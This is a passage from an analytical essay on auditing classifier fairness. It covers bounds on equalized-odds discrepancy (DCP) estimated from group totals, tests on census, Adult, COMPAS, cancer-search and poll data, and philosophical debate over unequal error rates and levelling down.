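The algorithm first fixes a baseline, so the groups no longer affect each other. Each group's contribution to the discrepancy is then a convex, piecewise linear function of f. Its minimum must be at one of four values of f, which are quick to check: either end of the range that the totals allow, the baseline's false positive rate, or the value at which m equals the baseline's miss rate.

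The remaining step is to choose the baseline. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that the best one either belongs to a short list of pairs of extreme rates or fits the totals of at least one group. The baselines that fit one group's totals form a line, so the algorithm searches one line per group instead of every possible pair of rates. It takes small steps where the discrepancy can change quickly and larger steps elsewhere. This matters for rare conditions because some cancer rates are around one in a million, and a two-dimensional grid that fine would have about 10¹² points.

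For classifiers with more than two classes, Sabato and colleagues can only calculate lower and upper bounds on minimum DCP.

### Tests on census data

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested how close minimum DCP comes to the true DCP, using classifiers for which they could calculate both. They took about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US Census, used state of work as the protected attribute, and created 410 yes-or-no prediction problems from the other attributes. For each problem, they trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on half of the records. From the other half, they calculated the true DCP and the state totals, then estimated minimum DCP from the totals alone.

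The median ratio of minimum to true DCP was 48% for the linear classifiers and 23% for the trees, and 97% of all the classifiers had a ratio of at least 10%. According to the paper's abstract, the experiments confirm that the bound is tight. That is too generous for the trees, since half of them had a true DCP more than four times the minimum. Still, recovering about half of the true DCP of a typical linear classifier from three numbers per state is impressive.

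Sabato and Yom-Tov conjecture that trees did worse because they make decisions locally, which may make them inherently less fair. That could explain a higher true DCP, but not why so little of it could be detected from the totals. Part of the reason might be that false positives and false negatives cancel out in the totals. DCP never exceeds error, so the minimum DCP can't exceed the minimum error, and both are zero whenever a classifier flags the right number of people in every group.

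Suppose the classifier in the screening example were always right about group A, but in group B missed 400 of the 1,000 people with the condition and wrongly flagged 400 of the 1,000 healthy people. It would flag exactly half of each group, as a perfect classifier would. Minimum DCP would be zero even though true DCP would be 8%, so a low minimum is never evidence that a classifier is fair.

The test was also easier than a real audit, because the totals and the true DCP came from the same records. An insurer's customers aren't a random sample of a state's residents, and government figures for diabetes are estimates.

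### Why two groups are not enough

Equalized odds makes a group's selection rate a linear function of its true rate. With common rates f and t, every group must satisfy

p = f + (t − f)π

If an auditor plots each group's selection rate against its true rate, the points for a fair classifier all lie on one straight line. A fair classifier has only two unknown rates, f and t, and each group adds one equation. Fifty states give fifty equations, so if the classifier is unfair, usually no pair of rates satisfies them all. With only two groups, the equations nearly always have a solution, just as a line can be drawn through any two points. Minimum DCP is then zero unless the solution puts f or t below 0% or above 100%.

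The exception is when the two groups have the same true rate, as in the screening example. Equalized odds then implies demographic parity, which the classifier fails, so it must fail equalized odds too. The minimum DCP is 1.1%, a little under a third of the true 3.6%.

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested the two-group case on the Adult income data and on ProPublica's COMPAS data. Black and white people make up more than 95% of the Adult sample, so race is close to a two-group attribute there even though it has five values. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary classifier and one that gave positive labels extra weight.

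| Classifier and protected attribute | True DCP | Minimum DCP | True error | Minimum error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, ordinary, sex | 5.10% | 0.52% | 16.18% | 2.66% |
| Adult, ordinary, race | 4.79% | 0.27% | 16.18% | 2.66% |
| Adult, weighted, sex | 7.49% | 2.07% | 17.33% | 3.53% |
| Adult, weighted, race | 6.00% | 0.52% | 17.33% | 3.67% |
| COMPAS, ordinary, race | 10.44% | 3.34% | 33.93% | 5.80% |
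| COMPAS, weighted, race | 10.91% | 3.59% | 33.98% | 3.67% |

In the first row's sample, 10.88% of women and 29.98% of men have high incomes, and the classifier predicts a high income for 8.45% and 27.21%. The line through these two points gives a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of about −2%. A negative rate is impossible, so the classifier can't be fair, but only a small departure from fairness is needed to fit the totals. The most favorable explanation is that the classifier makes no false positives and misses 9% of high-earning men and 22% of high-earning women, which gives the minimum DCP of 0.52%. In the COMPAS data, the line for the ordinary classifier gives a false positive rate of −25%, so the totals are much further from those of any fair classifier, and the minimum DCP is higher.

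For three of the six classifiers (the ordinary Adult classifier for both attributes and the ordinary COMPAS classifier), the same set of rates minimizes both DCP and error, so the frontier is a single point. All three have selection rates below the true rates in every group, so assuming no false positives gives the lowest error and also removes any unfairness among people with a negative label. An auditor would see no conflict between accuracy and fairness, but only because there are so few totals.

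With many groups, such as fifty states, small inaccuracies in the published figures will usually make minimum DCP positive even for a fair classifier, because the points won't lie exactly on a line. Minimum DCP is guaranteed to be a lower bound only when the totals are exact, so an auditor should check how much it changes when the totals vary within their margins of error.

### Cancer searches and election polls

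Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to a case where the true DCP was unknown. They wanted to find people with cancer among users of Microsoft's Bing search engine, as possible participants in an anonymous study. For each of 18 cancers, a simple classifier flagged US users who, in the first half of 2019, had typed a phrase such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the cancer's name. It ignored queries such as "do I have" and queries that mentioned a relative or a pet. For the true rates, they used official incidence figures for each state.

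They dropped eight cancers for which the classifier flagged more than twice or less than half as many people as it should have, and calculated frontiers for the other ten. The figures are relative to each cancer's prevalence. If the classifier's error is at most 35%, its DCP is at least 18% for thyroid cancer and at least 28% for skin cancer. With β = 3/4, which gives unfair treatment three times the weight of error, the minimum discrepancy is 23% for breast cancer and 42% for stomach cancer.

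These results can show that a classifier is bad. Sabato and Yom-Tov reasonably conclude that many of the ten must perform poorly, and that the lung cancer classifier is the most promising for further study because its frontier is the lowest. But a low frontier isn't evidence that the classifier works. The classifier could flag roughly the right number of people in each state and still pick the wrong people, and nobody had medical records to check.

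The paper also compares each cancer's DCP at the lowest possible error with the cost of treatment. It reports a correlation of 0.50, which it calls strong, and suggests that awareness and treatment may differ more between states when care is expensive. The plot labels only nine cancers, and with so few points a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

A related analysis used an artificial classifier that applied the national ratio of deaths to diagnoses in every state. Across ten cancers, its DCP correlated with the survival rate at 0.79. Sabato and Yom-Tov speculate that the quality of treatment matters more for cancers that people often survive. But differences in how thoroughly states screen for cancer could produce the same pattern, because these cancers cause few deaths relative to diagnoses and the DCP figures are divided by the death rate.

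For the 2016 US presidential election, they treated each of ten polls as a classifier that predicts whether each voter will choose the Democratic candidate. They took the selection rate in each state from the poll and the true rate from the official result. Later polls were not always better. Of two polls published on November 6, the first could have the lower error if its DCP was above 5%, but only the second could have a DCP below 5%. They suggest that the first poll may have used a more biased method. In 2020, Sabato and Yom-Tov had put this threshold at about 2%.

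The comparison shows which polls had state-by-state errors that no uniform rate of misclassification could explain. These errors are hard to call unfair, because a poll estimates a state's vote from a sample and need not predict how any particular person will vote, so there may be no confusion matrix to recover. Sampling error of a few points in each state would also produce a positive minimum DCP, even if the pollster used the same sound method everywhere.

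### Bounding gaps from the same totals

Sabato and Yom-Tov write that they know of no earlier attempt to estimate the properties of an existing classifier from aggregate statistics alone. The underlying problem, which social scientists call ecological inference, is much older. It involves working out how individuals behave from group totals, such as how members of each race voted from precinct results. According to *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), Duncan and Davis introduced a "method of bounds" in 1953 that gives the full range of individual-level associations consistent with the totals, though the range is often wide. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) finds very wide bounds on gaps in pass rates, which extra assumptions about the direction of effects narrow only slightly. Researchers who want a single estimate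 must assume more, and *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) urges them to test routinely how much their results depend on those assumptions.

This approach does not require DCP. The smallest possible value of the largest gap is the lowest D for which some set of rates fits every group's totals and no two groups differ by more than D in either rate. These conditions are linear, so standard software can find D exactly.

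For the ordinary Adult classifier, the totals in the paper imply a gap of at least 3.9 percentage points between men and women in either false positive rates or miss rates. For the ordinary COMPAS classifier, the gap between Black and white defendants is at least 11.1 points. For race in the Adult data, it is at least 12.5 points, although minimum DCP is only 0.27%. The large gap comes from the "Other" category, which is 0.83% of the sample. In that group, 18.5% of people have high incomes, but the classifier predicts high incomes for only 7.4%. A large disparity in such a small group adds little to DCP, and the group's figures are also more vulnerable to noise.

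Linear programming can also trace the full frontier between gap and error, because error is a linear function of the unknown rates. In the two-region example, a classifier whose largest gap is at most 10 points must have an error of at least 15.6%. In *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, Zhong and Tandon (2024) use individual records to draw a similar frontier for all possible classifiers on a dataset. For COMPAS, they estimate that accuracy can't exceed 69.5% with no gap, 72.3% with a gap of up to 5 points, or 80.1% with no limit on the gap.

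Linear programming also gives the largest possible gap. In the two-region example that is 100 points, since the classifier might miss everyone with the condition in the left region and no one in the right. Upper limits on discrepancy are similarly uninformative. Sabato and Yom-Tov point out in the 2020 paper that even a perfect classifier's totals are consistent with its having flagged only people without the condition, provided the condition is not too common.

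Better data narrow the range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers a lender that has individual decisions and outcomes but doesn't record race. A second dataset, such as the census, links race to surnames and places. The paper proves that the two datasets generally can't determine the gap between groups, and calculates the narrowest possible range for gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates. If the range excludes zero, the auditor has proof of a disparity, as with a positive minimum DCP.

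*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds a range of possible values for gaps and ratios in selection rates, by combining a bank's records with census data that share one variable, such as occupation. In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true value. The paper also suggests using the average of the possible values as an estimate. For the selection-rate gap, this average was almost unbiased, but its errors had a spread of about 15 points, so it is unreliable for any one classifier.

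### Putting a price on unfairness

DCP lets an auditor assign one cost to each person outside the baseline and another to each mistake, then add these up to get a total cost. An auditor using a rate gap would instead have to decide how much extra error to accept for each point by which the gap narrows.

The repair share has the same advantage, and its minimum is easier to find because the problem is still a linear program with the totals as constraints. For the accurate classifier in the two-region example, the minimum is 4.3%, since wrongly flagging another 86 healthy people in the right region would equalize the false positive rates.

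The choice between these two counts can change which classifier is judged better, even if β stays the same. With β = 0.7, the discrepancy is 10% for the accurate classifier and 7.5% for the fair one. If the repair share replaces DCP, the accurate classifier's score falls to 6% and it becomes the better of the two. Putting unfairness and error on the same scale therefore doesn't settle how to trade one against the other, and an auditor has to choose β for a particular count.

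The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, so a missed cancer counts no more than a false alarm. It applies a single weight to everyone outside the baseline, including people whom the classifier treats better than the baseline would. Anyone who is both outside the baseline and predicted wrongly still counts twice, which for the accurate classifier includes all 200 people outside the baseline.

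## Whether unequal rates mean unfair treatment

Assigning a penalty to each person outside the baseline assumes that unequal error rates are a harm in themselves, which some statisticians and philosophers deny. Their objection applies equally to rate gaps, ratios, the repair share and DCP, because all of them measure departures from equal rates.

### One rule, different error rates

Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients, estimates each patient's risk of having a disease, and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. Its estimates are correct, so 60% of the patients with an estimated risk of 60% have the disease.

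| Patients | Risk | Flagged | Have the disease | Do not have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 in group A | 10% | No | 50 | 450 |
| 500 in group A | 60% | Yes | 300 | 200 |
| 500 in group B | 40% | No | 200 | 300 |
| 500 in group B | 60% | Yes | 300 | 200 |

The false positive rate is 200/650, or 31%, in group A and 200/500, or 40%, in group B. The miss rate is 50/350, or 14%, in group A and 200/500, or 40%, in group B. With group A's rates as the baseline, 150 sick people and 67 healthy people in group B fall outside it, so DCP is about 11%. The largest gap is 26 points, in the miss rates. The clinic applied the same rule to everyone, and a patient with a given risk would have had the same result in either group, but an auditor would still call that gap a serious disparity.

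The rates differ because of patients who are far from the threshold. The unflagged half of group A is at very low risk, so the clinic misses few sick people there and correctly leaves many healthy people unflagged. The unflagged half of group B is only just below the threshold. Whether the clinic holds both groups to the same standard depends on the margin, the lowest risk at which it flags someone, but error rates average over everyone on either side of it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

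The problem first came up in tests of human decisions. Officers who search every driver whose probability of carrying contraband exceeds the same threshold can still find contraband more often in one group's cars than in another's. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel examined this in 2017 using data on police stops in North Carolina. The survey *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites their work to show that the problem is relevant.

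*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) estimates the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using a sample of about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they will test 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11% against 9%), and a larger share of them are above the threshold. To screen the same share of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then go untested, while some white Americans at low risk would have a blood test that isn't worthwhile.

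The threshold itself comes from costs and benefits. A test is worthwhile if the risk times the benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost of the test, so the threshold is

t = cost of the test / benefit of early treatment

If the benefit is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. If costs and benefits are the same for everyone, changing this threshold for one group makes some of its members worse off on average and helps nobody else.

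Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that is best for patients satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. The best policy will therefore almost never score zero on a gap or on DCP, but its score could still be low, because the theorem rules out only exact equality. An auditor who has good risk estimates can calculate the gap or DCP that a single threshold would produce, to see how much of the classifier's score that threshold accounts for.

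### When a single threshold is not enough

This defense of unequal rates requires accurate risk estimates for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that these estimates can be wrong. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone above the same score would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Similarly, if the diabetes model leaves out race, a nominal threshold of 1.5% works like a threshold of 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

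Estimates can also be correct on average but too coarse. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it scores people by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores may be accurate for each neighborhood as a whole, and the bank applies the same threshold to everyone, but it turns down creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighborhoods.

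The clinic might have the same defect without any bad intent. Suppose the 500 patients in group B with a risk of 40% are in fact 250 with a risk of 10% and 250 with a risk of 70%, and a test that the clinic doesn't offer would tell them apart. With the test, the clinic would flag 250 more people. Group B's miss rate would fall from 40% to 5%, but its false positive rate would rise from 40% to 55%. Total mistakes about the group would fall from 400 to 300. So group B would have a legitimate complaint, even though the clinic applied the same rule to everyone.

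Both types of measure would change little despite the improvement. The largest gap would fall from 26 points to 24, and DCP from 10.8% to 10.5%.

Recorded labels can be biased too. Police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offense, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Equalized odds relies on the same labels, so this is a problem for both sides of the dispute.

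Finally, someone has to choose whose interests count. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from profit maximization, which reflects the decision-maker's interests and not those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy wants researchers to study instead how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. The objection is weak for diabetes screening, where the patient bears most of the inconvenience and gets all of the health benefit, but much stronger for a bank, whose most profitable threshold may not be the best one for its customers. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different thresholds may be justified if, for example, detention harms one group more than another.

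### The dispute over equal error rates

COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of rearrest, made this dispute famous. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both claims were true. Police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool whose scores mean the same chance of rearrest for each group will generally have unequal error rates.

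Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. Long imagines a teacher who gives every paper an A or a B. In section 1 of the course, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The teacher therefore gives a B to two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 (10%) and to four of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

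One of those four, Filbert, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long answers that the teacher used the same procedure for both sections, so Filbert would have faced the same risk in section 1 and has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness between the groups.

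The numbers in the example don't quite support this. Of the 20 As in section 1, 18 are correct (90%), but of the 10 As in section 2, only six are (60%). The teacher is wrong about four papers in section 1 and eight in section 2. Section 2 may have written more borderline papers, or the teacher may have read its papers carelessly. If the teacher was careless, Filbert has an excellent reason to prefer section 1. Long's argument works only if the same paper would have received the same grade in either section, and error rates can't show whether it would. The argument refutes the view that unequal rates are unfair in themselves, but it doesn't rule out treating them as evidence of unfair treatment.

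Long's second argument is about a hypothetical government that uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate. To equalize it, the government would have to raise the risk threshold for Black defendants or lower it for white defendants, and so pay some white defendants while refusing Black defendants at the same risk. Equalizing only harmful errors, as a defender of equal error rates might propose, would also favor white defendants. The harmful error here would be refusing someone who should have been paid, and white defendants have the higher rate of that error (47.7% against 28.0%). I find it hard to see why fairness would require favoring them.

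In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, law professor Hellman (2020) argues that if a tool's ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, this is an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it doesn't make the tool unfair. The ratio shows how a tool trades one kind of mistake for the other. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures imply about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. Making algorithms more accurate would reduce the problem, and Hellman argues that the law leaves designers more room to use race for this purpose than many of them assume.

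An obvious objection is that this warning sign appears in almost every case. In the clinic example, the ratio between the two kinds of mistake is 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B, although the clinic weighed them identically for everyone. Long similarly argues that if any inequality in false positive rates counts as bias, nearly every predictive process is biased. On selection rates, *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule a crude test that will often flag the wrong practices for further scrutiny and miss others that deserve it.

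Hellman's position holds up against this reply if the auditor investigates. An auditor who asks why the clinic misses 40% of the sick people in group B could find out about the test it doesn't offer. The auditor can also check whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group, particularly near the threshold, and whether the labels are reliable. Corbett-Davies and Goel call error rates poor measures for detecting discriminatory algorithms, and they are right if the auditor looks only at those rates.

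### What the DCP baseline stands for

Long's view of fairness suggests an argument for DCP. If fairness concerns the procedure a person goes through, then someone who faced a harsher rule has a complaint even if the ordinary rule would have led to the same decision. Unlike the repair share, DCP would count that person, so in principle DCP better measures procedural wrongs.

DCP infers the rules from the rates, so in the clinic example it counts 217 people in group B as treated differently, even though the clinic used only one rule. The clinic also could not have given those people the baseline treatment. With the original risk estimates, any rule that wrongly flags only 31% of the healthy people in group B must miss at least 54% of the sick ones, whereas the baseline misses 14%.

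DCP can also be zero when each group has its own rule. Suppose the clinic decides to satisfy equalized odds using the original estimates. It would make the fewest mistakes by leaving group B alone and matching group A's rates to group B's. To do this, it would draw lots in group A, flagging 144 of the 500 patients with a risk of 10% and leaving out 174 of the 500 with a risk of 60%. DCP would be zero, even though a patient with a risk of 60% would have a 65% chance of being flagged in group A and a 100% chance in group B.

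Sabato and Yom-Tov write that people outside the baseline "suffer" a different prediction behavior, and they suggest a penalty for each person "treated unfairly". This wording makes the baseline a moral standard, but it is only the treatment that leaves the fewest people out.

Suppose group B had 2,000 patients instead of 1,000, with the same mix of risks and the original threshold. The best baseline would combine group B's miss rate of 40% with group A's false positive rate of 31%, a combination that neither group receives. The people treated differently from this baseline would be 133 healthy people in group B whom the clinic wrongly flags and 225 sick people in group A whom it correctly flags. DCP would be 358 out of 3,000, or 12%, and most of the people supposedly harmed would be patients whose illness the clinic had found.

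DCP still describes the rates correctly in this case, but it is a poor basis for a penalty. An auditor who wants a penalty could first choose a baseline on moral grounds, such as the lowest miss rate any group receives or an accepted standard of care, and then look for the smallest total. With group A's 14% as the standard, the clinic would owe an explanation for 300 sick people in the enlarged group B, and enlarging group B further could never shift the count to group A.

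### Levelling down

A developer can bring any of these measures to zero by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The clinic's lottery does this by causing 60 more false alarms and 90 more missed cases in group A, while changing nothing for group B. The error rate rises from 32.5% to 40%.

It might seem that the discrepancy, which adds error to DCP, would prevent this. With equal weights, however, the discrepancy is

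before the lottery: ½ × 10.8% + ½ × 32.5% = 21.7%

after the lottery: ½ × 0% + ½ × 40% = 20%

The lottery therefore improves the score while causing 150 more mistakes and helping nobody. The same is true for any β above 0.41.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is a normal result of enforcing equal rates. The paper imagines a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first changes some uncertain predictions for Black patients from low risk to high risk. This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, which is worthwhile for a deadly disease. A gap remains when further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can still close it by changing some predictions for white patients from high risk to low risk,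 so that the system misses more of their cancers too.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who maximizes accuracy under a fairness constraint loses the least accuracy by changing the predictions the classifier is least confident about. Both groups have such predictions, so changing some in each group closes the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy than improving outcomes for only the worse-off group, which would mean overriding predictions that are more likely to be right.

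Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with example code from Fairlearn, run on the Adult income data. They enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn, using deeper decision trees than the original code. Each time, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. An example from IBM's toolkit gave the same result. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) similarly reports that, on one artificial dataset, a constraint meant to equalize the share of positive predictions that are wrong raised that share in both groups.

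Making one group worse off isn't always wrong. If a college has a fixed number of places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men. Levelling down can also be a protest that puts pressure on an institution. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. They contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. But diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so neither scarcity nor protest normally justifies missing more cancers.

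An auditor can't detect levelling down from a gap or DCP, because each combines the groups' rates into one number. Also reporting overall error doesn't solve this. Suppose a new version of the screening classifier from the first section misses 25% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in each group. DCP falls from 3.6% to zero and error falls from 18% to 15%, but the classifier now misses 1,000 sick people in group A instead of 800.

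The report should therefore give each group's miss rate and false positive rate before and after the change. If there is no earlier version, the developer can train a classifier on the same data without the fairness constraint for comparison. These figures only show that group A lost something. To learn whether the loss was necessary, the developer must test how much group B could gain from a classifier that leaves group A's results unchanged.

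Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum standards, such as a lowest acceptable true positive rate for every group. Making a group worse off doesn't help a developer meet such a standard. On the Adult data, they required a minimum selection rate and gradually raised it. The disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. This approach usually reduces accuracy more than an ordinary constraint does for the same level of equality, and someone has to decide what the minimum should be.

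Such an improvement can even worsen the scores on measures of equal rates. Suppose the clinic decides that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm and lowers its threshold to one third for everybody. It would then flag everyone in group B, which would catch the 200 cases it used to miss but add 300 false alarms. Nothing would change for group A. By the clinic's weights this is a clear gain, but the largest gap would rise from 26 points to 69, and DCP from 11% to 25%.
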